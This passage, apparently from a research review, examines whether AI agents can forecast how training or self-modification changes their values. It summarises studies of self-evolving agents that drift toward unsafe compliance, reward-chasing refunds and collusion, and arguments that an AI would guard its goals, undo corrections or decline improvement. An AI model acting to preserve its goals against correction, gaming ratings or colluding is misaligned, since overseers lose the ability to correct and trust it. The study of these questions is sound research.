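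If so, an agent can make a rough forecast without much introspection by identifying the values it learned in the last stage of its training and expecting those to weaken. If the hospital had added the scheduler's regard for free days late in training, new examples could weaken it even if they didn't involve free days.

I would not rely heavily on this result. An average over 24 traits depends on which traits the researchers picked, and several of theirs are unpleasant ones that are plausibly correlated. Fine-tuning on neutral data gives a cleaner measure of what training does in general, and its effects were smaller and the models predicted much less of them.

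Hunter and colleagues also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Ye and colleagues found that retraining on some datasets does not reproduce their side effects, so a single run may mislead. Two of the three models have only nine billion parameters. Larger models may predict their own changes better, although the results for Nemotron, the larger model, show no sign of this. Nobody knows how accurately an ideal forecaster could predict these changes.

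### Reading the training data

Chen and colleagues got much better forecasts by asking a language model for less. Their system uses four numbers:

- how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs on other data
- how coherently the new data push a model towards that failure
- how broadly the data push it towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model already fails before training.

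Language models inspect the data and supply the second and third of the four numbers. A simple statistical formula, fitted to the earlier runs, then turns all four into a probability. The system scored 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when it received the same four numbers and had to combine them itself.

The system also beat a forecaster that could see how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data. This doesn't necessarily count against trial runs, because the system's formula also relies on earlier runs for its first number and all its weights. Its success suggests that a model can extract useful information from training data even if it is poor at predicting the effects of training on that data.

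Forecasts from data tend to become accurate about the direction of a change before they become accurate about its size. *From Data to Behavior* describes one case.

The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) correctly predicted that a certain dataset would increase one Qwen model's preference for pandas, but it underestimated the change. It predicted that the model would choose pandas 23.2% of the time, and after fine-tuning the figure was 63.4%. On another Qwen model, the prediction took less than a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. That saving might be worthwhile for the scheduler if it only needed a warning, but not if it had to know whether its regard for free days would decline slightly or collapse.

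Other researchers tried to forecast changes in a model's ranking of 265 values. They estimated the direction in which each training example would push the model's activations, averaged these estimates over the dataset, and compared the average with a direction for each value. The forecasts were mostly better than chance, but the researchers call the overall results somewhat inconclusive. Many of the values rose or fell together depending on whether the model had come to refuse more or fewer requests, so much of the success may come from predicting the change in refusals.

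In one experiment, researchers trained a model on pairs of answers to prefer the safer one in each pair. Their forecasting method predicted that the model would become safer, but it became less safe because it learned to imitate the preferred answers, which were less safe than what it would have written itself. A forecaster who looks only at the data would miss this. The scheduler could check for it by drawing up its own roster for each training case and comparing it with the preferred one in the data. Anyone else with a copy of the scheduler could do the same.

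### Training a model to forecast its own training

Since models forecast badly when somebody simply asks them, one might train them to do it better. Researchers tried this in a preliminary experiment with pairs of advice topics, such as careers and finance. A single training step goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on answers about the first topic, for instance slightly harmful career advice.
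2. Ask the copy a question about the second topic, such as how much to invest, and record its answer. It may recommend putting everything into shares.
3. Show the original model a few of the career examples and ask it the same question.
4. Adjust the original model so that its answer comes closer to the copy's.

After enough of these steps, the model should be able to look at a sample of training data and answer as it would after training on all of it. Models don't reliably do this without help. For example, putting insecure code in a prompt doesn't produce emergent misalignment, although fine-tuning on the same code does.

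The researchers split 100 topics in half. They trained on the 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs in which both topics came from the first half, and tested on pairs with at least one topic from the second half. A judge scored how harmful the predicted and real answers were, and the error was the gap between the two scores.

The method failed with a model of 0.5 billion parameters. A forecast made without considering what the model had trained on was more accurate, apparently because the choice of training topic hardly affected such a small model. The method did succeed with a model of 4 billion parameters, beating every comparison except actual fine-tuning.

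But it is no longer very surprising when harmful advice on one topic leads to harmful advice on another. The researchers wanted to test the method on effects that people can't foresee, but they failed to reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. In one of their odder examples, they fine-tuned a model to call places by old names, such as Danzig for what is now the Polish city of Gdańsk, and then asked it which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive. The original model named Ukraine and Russia, while the fine-tuned one named Poland and Germany. The trained forecaster correctly predicted that the answers would change, but it expected them to be Belgium and Montenegro.

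The method also shares a problem that Blandfort and Pawar found in ordinary self-prediction, which is that a model's behaviour changes as it learns to predict itself. The recorded answers come from copies of the original model, so by the end of training the forecaster is predicting how fine-tuning would have changed an earlier version of itself.

### Whether competence is easier to foresee

The scheduler wants to retrain because it expects to plan better, and it may have more reason for that expectation than for any belief about its values. In 62 of Hunter and colleagues' 72 attempts to raise a trait by fine-tuning, the trait rose noticeably. As a rough comparison, someone who always predicted that training would work as intended would have been right 86% of the time, while the models correctly predicted the direction of the side effects 60% of the time.

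Forecasts of ordinary training progress are better still, at least when the forecaster can watch the start. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and showed language models the first 20% of each, along with its settings and a description. The models had to predict the rest of the curve. Zhao and colleagues scored them by

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of assuming that the curve stays flat),

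so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than repeating the last value. On loss curves, which record how badly a model still predicts its training data, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.66. A purely mathematical curve fitter that knew nothing about the experiment reached 0.62.

Loss usually falls smoothly, and past loss contains most of the available information about future loss. Rewards in reinforcement learning are noisier. In predicting them, the best language model reached 0.43 and the best curve fitter in the main comparison reached 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. Seeing related runs cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%. Similarly, other models' fine-tuning runs were the best predictor of spillover.

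The comparison with values isn't quite fair, because these forecasters saw a fifth of the run, while the models that forecast their own traits saw nothing. In a small experiment that comes closer to a forecast made in advance, Zhao and colleagues trained a model with and without a code change that took effect only after the part of the curve they showed. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

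Changes in a model's competence should be easier to predict than changes in its values. Training is designed to lower the loss and measures it at every step, and thousands of public logs show how it usually falls. A model's regard for its users changes only as a side effect of training, and nobody records it at every step. A low loss doesn't show that a model's values stayed the same either, since the model trained to write insecure code learned that task well and its values still changed.

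Tools for predicting the results of fine-tuning reflect this difference. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a tool that uses statistics of the data and a few short trial runs to estimate how well a model will perform, and warns against using it as a safety filter. The scheduler could use such a tool to find out whether its examples are likely to improve its plans for next winter, but it would have to retrain a copy and test it to learn how they would affect its regard for free days.

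## Which way values move: measured drift and rival predictions

A hospital can learn what one round of training does to its scheduler by retraining a copy and testing it. But some AI agents now change themselves repeatedly while they work, and researchers have begun to measure how their behaviour shifts.

### Agents that change themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents built on language models that modify themselves to do their tasks better. They looked for harmful side effects that nobody had intended, along four routes:

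- Model: the agent trains its own parameters on problems it sets itself, or on its recent failures.
- Memory: the agent saves past attempts, or lessons from them, and reads them before a new task.
- Tools: the agent writes or downloads programs and reuses them later.
- Workflow: the system rearranges the steps by which it produces an answer.

| Route | Model | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
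|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Safe answers to harmful requests | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model | A small agent that operates a computer | Risky tasks in which it did something unsafe | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
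| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The first three rows come from a training method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results of running the code. Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after this training, and safety fell in all 14 comparisons. They also trained two models this way themselves, testing them every ten steps, and safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

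Memory could change an agent much more suddenly. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved well for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. This result came from one model, tested on ten queries at a time. In a larger test, the researchers wrote the memories by hand and gave them to seven leading models. One model told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business 71.8% of the time with the memories, and never without them.

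The optimised workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and tended to pick the most detailed. When asked for malicious code, it selected a working program over one that only printed a description of the attack.

The tool experiments are weaker evidence of drift because they include no earlier measurement for comparison. Eight models each wrote a tool for a harmless job and then received a similar job in which using the tool carelessly would be dangerous. They acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, but they may have been just as careless before they had any tools.

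### Rewards and imitation

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose two ways an agent could abandon its trained behaviour. In self-interested exploration, the agent breaks a rule, gets a good result and then breaks it more often. In imitative strategy diffusion, it sees other agents profit from breaking the rule and copies them. In their experiments, the agent's parameters stay fixed, and it learns only from a record of earlier rounds in its prompt.

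To test the first mechanism, they gave models math problems and let them either use a coding tool, which deducted 0.7 points, or reason unaided, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raises the expected score if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

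The models practised on easy problems and were then given hard ones. One version of Qwen3-4B, which the researchers had trained to use the tool, used it on 57.3% of hard problems at the start and on 17.2% after five rounds. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. On an average hard problem, it avoided about 0.2 points in penalties for using the tool but lost 0.7 points through wrong answers, so "self-interested" seems the wrong word. The model had kept a habit that raised its score on easy problems and applied it to hard problems, where it lowered its score.

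For the second mechanism, eight agents each decide whether to collude. If enough do, each colluder's capital grows by a fifth. Otherwise, it shrinks by a fifth. Agents that don't collude keep what they have. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with another. These percentages match 43, 32 and 20 decisions out of 56, so the samples are probably small. Over three rounds, the rates climbed again. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

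Training worked better in a third experiment, in which agents bargained over a number that some had to push up and others down. Before training, Qwen3-4B sometimes abandoned its assigned role, more often in later rounds. After training on examples of agents playing their roles, it rarely did so in any of the six rounds.

### Replications and a counterexample

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents behave worse after several rounds merely because their prompts have become longer. They let agents built on seven models collect memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful web tasks without the memories and 51% with them. When given extra instructions of the same length instead, it carried out 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 22% with memories and stayed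 at 17% with the extra instructions.

The researchers' explanation is that agents learn from memories of completed tasks how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more memories made GPT-4o less safe, even though each memory was harmless. When agents also stored memories of refusing, they did less harm but began to refuse harmless requests.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures as reusable "skills". In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup, and the agent sends out that person's files too. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and skill-saving method that the researchers tested, and in 15 the harm carried over into a new session with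 only harmless tasks. Because 9 of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious by design, the study is stronger evidence that the effects of bad experience persist than that agents become unsafe on their own.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found the opposite when they rewarded models only for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. Safety stayed the same or improved on five sets of harmful requests.

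They also explain when this should happen. Suppose a model can answer a request in several ways. Let g be the chance that a given way succeeds and s the chance that it is safe. Training multiplies the probability of each way by w = exp(g/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. The average safety of the answers then changes by

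Cov(s, w) / E(w),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if safer ways also tend to succeed more often, and E is the average before training.

Suppose the scheduler draws up half its rosters carefully and half quickly. Careful rosters fill every shift 60% of the time and always respect free days, while quick ones fill every shift 90% of the time and respect free days half the time. If the reward is for filling every shift and β is 0.3, the share of careful rosters falls from 50% to 27%, and the share of all rosters that respect free days falls from 75% to 63%. If both methods filled every shift equally often, neither share would change.

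A reward for mathematics is zero for every answer to a harmful request, so this formula gives all those answers the same weight, and training should not change how the model treats harmful requests. But the formula deals with each request separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on mathematics could still affect those answers. The self-trained models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, although they also earned their rewards from code that a program could check. Checkable rewards are evidently not enough by themselves to keep a model safe. Other differences between the two kinds of training, such as who sets the problems and when training stops, may matter more.

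### Changed values or changed behaviour

Several of these results can be explained without any change of values. In the collusion game, an agent that cares only about its capital should collude as soon as it thinks success is more likely than not. In one run, five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The three that held back at first had learned something about the others, but they could have had the same goal throughout.

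When an agent's behaviour changes through its stored memories, the model's parameters stay the same, and deleting the memories restores the old behaviour. Whether the agent itself has changed depends on whether one counts the memories as part of it, as Shao and colleagues do. Even then, the new behaviour seems shallow. When the researchers added one sentence telling the models to treat their memories as references instead of rules, the rate of unsafe actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, which would be unlikely if the models deeply wanted to act that way.

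Self-training is a better candidate for changing final goals because it alters the parameters. But a model that refuses fewer harmful requests may care less about harm, or may only be worse at recognising it. The computer-use agent avoided phishing sites before training and clicked on them afterwards, which looks more like lost caution than a new goal. To show that a final goal had changed, researchers would have to show that the agent pursues something new in many kinds of situation, without its memories, and even when that interferes with what it used to pursue.

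Neither Shao and colleagues nor Han and colleagues asked their agents for a forecast, but a prediction that self-training would make these models less safe would have been right in all 14 cases. Making that prediction requires only the results of earlier runs, not introspection. The prediction also fits the drift away from recently trained traits that Hunter and colleagues measured. The size of the change was much harder to predict, since it ranged from under 3 percentage points to more than 30.

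The sudden collapses depended on events outside the agent, such as one customer's rating or the first moves of seven other agents. The agent could have known that it follows ratings, but not which rating would come. But a memory or a skill is text that somebody can read before the agent adopts it. Mao and colleagues had a language model inspect every new skill, cut out unsafe steps and track how the skill performed later. Harm in new sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. An agent that changes itself by writing notes may therefore be able to foresee much more than one that changes its parameters.

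### A present goal that judges every revision

These agents kept whatever changes scored well. A far more capable agent might first consider whether a change was desirable, and there are four rival predictions about what would then happen to its values.

One prediction is that a self-modifying agent's values would stay as they are, because the agent judges every revision by its present goal, as Omohundro argued. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the AI keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments, it will repair the fault, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But it has no reason to consider its desire for giant cheesecakes a fault.

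This assumes that the agent judges by one settled goal, but a trained network may have several that are active at different times. For example, the scheduler's present goal would depend on the date if it gave most weight to filled shifts at the end of each month, when managers read its reports, and to free days the rest of the time.

A defender can reply that such an agent has good reason to stop changing its values. Mid-month, the scheduler's goals favor preventing its later self from cancelling everyone's leave, and at the end of the month they favor preventing its earlier self from granting so much. Either self could fix its own goal permanently, or the two could agree on a compromise. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* makes the related point that, under strong goal pursuit, a property of a mind lasts only if something makes it last.

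I find this reply convincing, but it supports only the claim that values eventually stop changing. The scheduler can't use that claim to predict its final values, which could depend on whether it gets permission to rewrite itself on the 15th or the 30th.

An agent would count against the first prediction if it let its final goal change even though it understood that goal, foresaw what the revision would do and faced no threats or tempting bargains. Losing the goal by accident would not count.

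### Convergence on moral truth

The second prediction is that very intelligent agents will come to hold the same values because those values are correct. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) contrasts two views that bear on this prediction. One, which goes back to David Hume, is that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any values. The other goes back to Immanuel Kant and holds that being fully rational includes being moral, so a sufficiently rational machine would be moral.

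The argument for convergence depends on three claims: moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and it would then act on them. Moral realists accept the first claim, and many would accept the second. The third is much harder to defend, because an agent might know that an action is wrong and not care. Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake baker has a reason to correct false beliefs, since they interfere with its baking, but learning that giant cheesecakes are morally worthless would not interfere with it.

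Steve Petersen (2017), in *Superintelligence as Superethical*, offers a way around this. If designers can't write down a complex final goal, the agent has to learn it, so it has to reason about its own goals instead of consulting a fixed one as the cheesecake baker does. Petersen adds that a superintelligence would see no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so its reasoning about goals might be ethical reasoning.

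The scheduler shows both the appeal of this idea and its limits. If it isn't sure whether compulsory training counts as a free day, it has to think about what free days are for, which quickly leads it to consider what the nurses want. But it already cared about the nurses, whereas an agent trained to gather metal could reason just as carefully about whether an alloy counts as metal without ever considering anyone's welfare. If that agent saw that the line between its own goals and other people's is blurred, it might become more considerate, or it might only become less sure which goals are its own.

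Evidence against convergence would come from highly capable agents that started with different goals, agreed about the facts, understood every moral argument and still wanted different things. Agreement between them would be weaker evidence for convergence if they had all learned from the same human writing. Current results are barely relevant to this question. In Shao and colleagues' memory test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily led astray, despite its strong abilities, and GPT-5 the least. Ability alone didn't prevent this, but neither model was thinking about ethics in any depth.

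### The same reflections in a different order

Yudkowsky and Soares expect reflection to move an agent's values further in the direction they already lean. When people reflect on their values, they don't conclude that they should spend their lives spreading their genes, although evolution selected them for roughly that. They use the values they already have to decide what they would like to be. An AI would do the same, but the values it starts with may be strange.

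They also expect small accidents to matter. Some of their acquaintances trace their adult outlook to one thought they had on a particular day, at about the age of six. If something had interrupted that thought, it might never have come back. (These are adults' memories of childhood, and nobody can rerun a childhood to check them.)

Here is how order alone could make a difference. Suppose the scheduler values three things about the nurses: that they get enough rest, that they get the free days they ask for, and that it consults them before changing a roster. It plans to carry out two reflections:

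- Prune: drop anything that now serves only as a means to something else it values.
- Merge: take the two values that are most alike and replace them with one that explains both.

If the agent prunes first, it notices that it consults the nurses to learn which days they want. It can now predict those days from their past requests, so it drops consultation. Only rest and requested days are left to merge. The agent decides that both matter because they are good for the nurses, so it ends up valuing the nurses' well-being.

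If the agent merges first, it combines requested days and consultation, which seem most alike because both give nurses control over their own time. It adopts that control as a value. When it then prunes, it keeps consultation, because consultation is now part of what it values and a good prediction can't replace it.

| | Prune, then merge | Merge, then prune |
|---|---|---|
| Values at the start | Rest, requested days, consultation | Rest, requested days, consultation |
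| After the first reflection | Rest, requested days | Rest, control over their own time |
| After the second reflection | Well-being | Rest, control over their own time |
| A nurse asks for Monday off, but Thursday would do her more good | She gets Thursday | She gets Monday |

Neither scheduler has made a mistake in reasoning, and each would defend its result. The first would regard nurses' control over their time as useful only when it makes them better off. The second would object that pursuing well-being means overruling people about their own lives. Yudkowsky and Soares use curiosity to illustrate the pruning step. An AI that isn't fond of its curiosity may delete the impulse after concluding that it can calculate which questions are worth investigating, while an AI that already loved curiosity for its own sake would keep it.

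A careful agent could try its reflections in every order before committing itself. That is easy with two reflections, but ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the agent could instead sample some of them. If nearly all led to the same values, it could make a confident forecast, and order would matter much less than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

If they led to different places, the scheduler would have to choose. Joe Carlsmith (2021) discusses a human version of this problem in *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. Many philosophers think a person should value what she would value after ideal reflection. Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, that they may give different answers, and that nothing outside her determines which is right, so she has to decide for herself. The scheduler is in the same position, because its original three values don't determine whether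 well-being or control matters more when they conflict.

This prediction is unusually easy to test. Researchers could give copies of one model the same reflections in many different orders and compare the resulting values. If the copies consistently ended up with the same values, that would count against the prediction, at least for that model. Even if order does matter, the resulting values wouldn't necessarily be bad. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to remove any early traces of kindness it has. That further assumes the AI won't be attached to them, and both of the schedulers above remain kind.

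### Goals that grow out of experience

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), the AI researcher Pei Wang defends a fourth prediction, that an intelligent system's goals never stop changing. Wang defines intelligence as adapting to the world with too little knowledge and too few resources. An intelligent system therefore can't work out everything its goals imply. It derives new goals from its original goals using beliefs that may be wrong, and the new goals may conflict with one another or stop serving the original ones. Wang concludes that designers can't fix an AI's values in advance and must instead educate it as parents do a child.

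Luke Muehlhauser, who ran an AI safety institute, replies that Wang has described changes in an agent's means. He argues that experience will teach an agent new ways to reach its final goals, but that the agent will still have reason to protect those goals.

Wang answers that an agent's original goals don't always keep dominating its decisions. Some human evidence supports him. Yudkowsky and Soares, who largely share Muehlhauser's view of idealised agents, describe someone who drives the same way to the supermarket a hundred times and grows fond of the drive itself, so that a means becomes something like an end. The same could easily happen to a machine that stores a derived goal and, to save effort, never checks where it came from. The customer service agent began giving refunds to earn good ratings. If it kept giving them after the ratings stopped, that would be a small example of what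 Wang describes.

Both may be right about different agents. An agent with plenty of computing power could trace every derived goal back to its source and discard those that no longer help, but an agent that is always short of time could not. Wang thinks every intelligent system is always short of time, so his view would be weakened if an agent learned from varied experience for years and kept changing its methods but held on to the same final goals.

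Predicting the values of an agent like Wang's requires predicting its experience. The scheduler can't know what it will learn next winter. But the hospital controls some of what the scheduler will see, so it might predict the scheduler's values better than the scheduler can.

In 2026 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed goals that repair themselves. He treats a value as an attractor, a state that a system tends to return to after a disturbance, like a marble in a bowl. Before allowing a change, the system compares how much the change would disrupt the value with how much disruption it can repair. Like Wang, Goertzel compares teaching an AI values to raising a child, calling alignment "just good parenting" in the interview *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*.

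One reader of the proposal objects that the system can detect movement away from a value but can't distinguish damage from improvement. Suppose the scheduler has always counted compulsory training as a free day, and the hospital corrects this. A scheduler that was very good at repairing its values might undo the correction. Another reader points out that repairing one value may harm others, so a mind with many values may never return to its original ones.

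Goertzel could reply that a system should treat a correction differently if it understands and accepts the reasons behind the change. But then something besides the repair mechanism has to judge those reasons, and the first three predictions disagree about what that would be. Researchers could test the proposal by damaging some of a system's values and correcting others. If the system reversed the damage and the corrections equally well, it would be preserving its values without being able to improve them.

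### From today's agents to reflective ones

These measurements don't show which prediction is right, because none of the agents compared a proposed change with its present goals before accepting it. In most cases, people had built a procedure that kept any change that improved performance. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that such a procedure can cause drift if it leaves out a constraint, because it can then keep changes that violate that constraint. The survey presents this as a possible mechanism and doesn't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

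The mechanism should apply to more capable agents if they select changes in the same way. If a better planner still judged its upgrades only by filled shifts, it would protect free days no better than a worse one, and it might find more ways to sacrifice them.

These numbers probably won't hold for other agents. Many of the models are small, and most of the tests measure refusals, which developers train into models fairly late. An agent that cared about people from the start of training might drift more slowly or in a different direction. An agent that understood itself much better might also notice the drift and reverse it, which would fit the first prediction.

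The scheduler can still make a rough forecast without deciding which prediction is right. It can check its past rosters to see whether it filled more shifts when it ignored free days. If it did, and it accepts every change that fills more shifts, it should expect to give free days less weight over time.

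## An AI that declines to improve itself

A scheduler that expects an upgrade to make it care less about free days could decline the upgrade. Writers on AI risk have usually expected AIs to improve themselves instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts self-improvement among the goals that help an agent reach almost any other goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will. Salib argues that most such systems would have good reasons not to improve themselves.

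He argues that the usual reasons for fearing very capable AI also apply when its maker is an AI. A capable system could have almost any goal, resources and self-preservation would be useful for nearly all of them, and it is hard to make sure that the system shares its maker's goals. In one of his examples, a paperclip AI builds a stronger system and sends it to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on.

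### AI1 and AI2

Salib calls the original system AI1 and the improved one AI2. AI1 is the system described earlier that has come to love bending metal, although its written objective rewards making paperclips. It can produce AI2 in three ways.

A paperclip-making AI (AI1) could build a separate system (AI2) and give it a copy of the written objective. If the objective credits each system only with the paperclips it makes itself, AI2 gains nothing from AI1's paperclips and competes with it for metal. The two would have no reason to compete if the objective credited both with every paperclip in the world. But designers probably didn't write such an objective, because a system rewarded for other people's paperclips would learn very little about making them.

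AI1 could avoid the rivalry by tying AI2 to the same objective, with one piece of code on one machine producing a single score for both. Or it could retrain itself under that objective and become AI2, leaving no second system to compete with. Either way, AI2 could still come to value the faster method of casting, as in the earlier example. AI2 would then be an improvement by the written objective but a disaster by AI1's own standard, because the metal now goes into moulds.

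All three methods can therefore fail unless AI1 cares about the written objective itself, or can find the parameters that encode its love of bending and build that love into AI2. Learning what its designers wanted wouldn't change AI1's own goals, just as learning about evolution doesn't make people prioritize passing on their genes.

He expects this kind of mismatch to be normal, partly because early habits persist. Once a system has begun to earn reward by bending, getting better at bending is easier than switching to another goal. But if early habits persist, retraining also looks safer for AI1's goal than building a new system. AI2 would start with AI1's parameters, and so with its goal of bending, and further training might strengthen that goal instead of replacing it. AI1 therefore has to estimate how likely its goal is to survive.

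### How sure AI1 has to be

Salib gives no numbers, but a simple example shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that, by AI1's present goal, staying as it is has a value of 100. An improved successor that keeps the goal is worth 1,000, and one that doesn't is worth −500. If p is the chance that the successor keeps the goal, improvement pays when

1,000p − 500(1 − p) > 100,

which means when p is above 40%. AI1 could be more likely than not to lose its goal and still do better, on average, by going ahead.

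If a failed successor is worth −L, the threshold is (100 + L) / (1,000 + L).

| Loss from a successor that drops the goal (L) | Chance of keeping the goal that AI1 needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 500 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 70% |
| 8,000 | 90% |
| 89,000 | 99% |

The first row is awkward for Salib, who describes an improved AI as an existential threat to the original. If AI1 cares only about how much metal it bends, the worst possible future is one where it bends none, which is worth 0. It should then accept a nearly nine-in-ten chance of destruction for a slightly better than one-in-ten chance of bending ten times as much metal.

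An agent needs better odds of keeping its goal if some futures have negative value under that goal, or if it has little to gain from improving itself. A scheduler that cares about the nurses might consider a ward run by a successor indifferent to them much worse than a ward with no scheduler. An agent that already achieves 95 of a possible 100 units needs a 95% chance of keeping its goal, even when failure is worth 0. So the argument gives modest agents more reason to decline self-improvement than it gives the single-minded maximisers that worry people most.

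A forecast can be useful without being certain. With the same 40% threshold and a 30% chance of keeping its goal, AI1 declines to improve itself and gets 100 if it has no further information. A forecaster that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the goal would survive, would predict "safe" in 38% of cases (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). In those cases, the goal has a 63% chance of surviving (0.24 / 0.38). If AI1 improves itself only when the forecast is "safe", its expected value rises from 100 to 232.

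If a forecaster is right 60% of the time, a forecast of "safe" raises the chance of safety to only 39%, so AI1 would decline to improve itself whatever the forecast. The models that Hunter and colleagues tested were right about the direction of their own changes about 60% of the time, though they were answering a different question.

### Improvements that leave goals alone

AI1 could also make exact copies of itself, without training. The copies become rivals if the goal refers to whoever holds it. Salib thinks most learned goals will refer to their holder, because training rewards a system for what it does itself. Even copies that share a goal may not serve it well together, since companies and governments often act in ways that differ from their members' goals.

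Running on faster hardware seems safer still, and Salib accepts that it carries relatively little risk. But he notes that AI1 might have to build a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing, and that great speed could change its priorities. Suppose the scheduler ran 1,000 times faster. In the ten minutes a nurse takes to answer a question, it could do as much computing as it now does in a week, so it might stop asking. If it consulted nurses only to learn which days they wanted, it would have changed its methods but kept its goal. If it valued consultation for its own sake, it would still have that value, though acting on it would mean a much longer wait relative to its computing speed.

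Some readers objected that many other improvements are just as safe. An AI could gather better knowledge of the world, add tools such as a search engine, or train narrow programs for particular jobs. It might go well beyond human ability this way without risking its goals. Salib, replying on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, agreed that some improvements are less risky but thought they were also less likely to transform what an AI can do. He suggested limiting the term "self-improvement" to changes that could plausibly alter a model's goals in unplanned ways.

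This makes his argument more convincing but its prediction weaker. An AI that avoids every change of that kind may still become extremely capable if the safe changes add up. Whether they do depends on the technology rather than on AI1's motives.

Another reader suggested improving in small steps, checking after each one and keeping a backup. Salib answered that a successor with new goals wouldn't want to restore the backup. He agreed that an AI might be able to predict a change in its values just before it happened and stop, but he doubted this would work unless the AI could interpret the relevant parameters. The backup is more useful if the successor doesn't control it. The hospital could hold it, or an unmodified copy of AI1 could run the checks and decide whether to restore the old version.

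### An AI that knows what its offspring would want

Before Salib, the economist Gans used an economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue that an AI might decline to improve itself. In his model, agents differ in strength, and any agent can take everything that weaker agents own. A paperclip AI starts with no strength. If it could simply spend resources on becoming stronger, it might end up with everything.

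Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that only an AI specialised in gaining power can gain it. If an AI built to make paperclips switched on such a specialist, the specialist would soon be stronger and would take the paperclip AI's resources too, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches one on.

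An AI that declines to improve itself will still switch on other AIs that specialize in research. These AIs have no power of their own, so it can withhold resources from them. They also have the same reason as their maker not to create an AI that specializes in power.

The paperclip AI might try to give the power specialist a safer goal, such as gathering resources, handing them over and then stopping. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had enough power to finish the job. It might also be unable to restart after switching itself off. It would therefore keep some resources and continue to gain power.

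The AI in this model declines because it knows exactly what its offspring would want, while Salib's AI1 declines because it can't tell what AI2 would want. A refusal to self-improve is therefore poor evidence about how well an AI can predict its future values.

Salib considers two parts of this model highly debatable: its reliance on specialists and its assumption that the AI can't solve the alignment problem. Gans leaves open what happens if an AI improves by reprogramming itself. If the AI can ensure that its modified self keeps its original goals, it no longer has this reason to hold back.

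### Which ability comes first

Whether a given AI declines depends, on Salib's account, on the order in which it acquires three abilities:

- improving itself
- apprehending the risk, which means understanding that an improved version might have conflicting goals
- aligning its successor, which means making the improved version share its goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
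|---|---|---|
| Improve, apprehend, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, apprehend | Improves without ever pausing | High |
| Apprehend, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Apprehend, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself | Low |
| Align, apprehend, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
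| Align, improve, apprehend | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects the third order because he thinks easier abilities will usually appear before harder ones. To recognize the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be very good at machine learning research. Alignment is harder still, because capable AIs that share their maker's goals are only one of the many kinds a researcher could build. He finds the same ranking among people. Most can follow a film about dangerous machines, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

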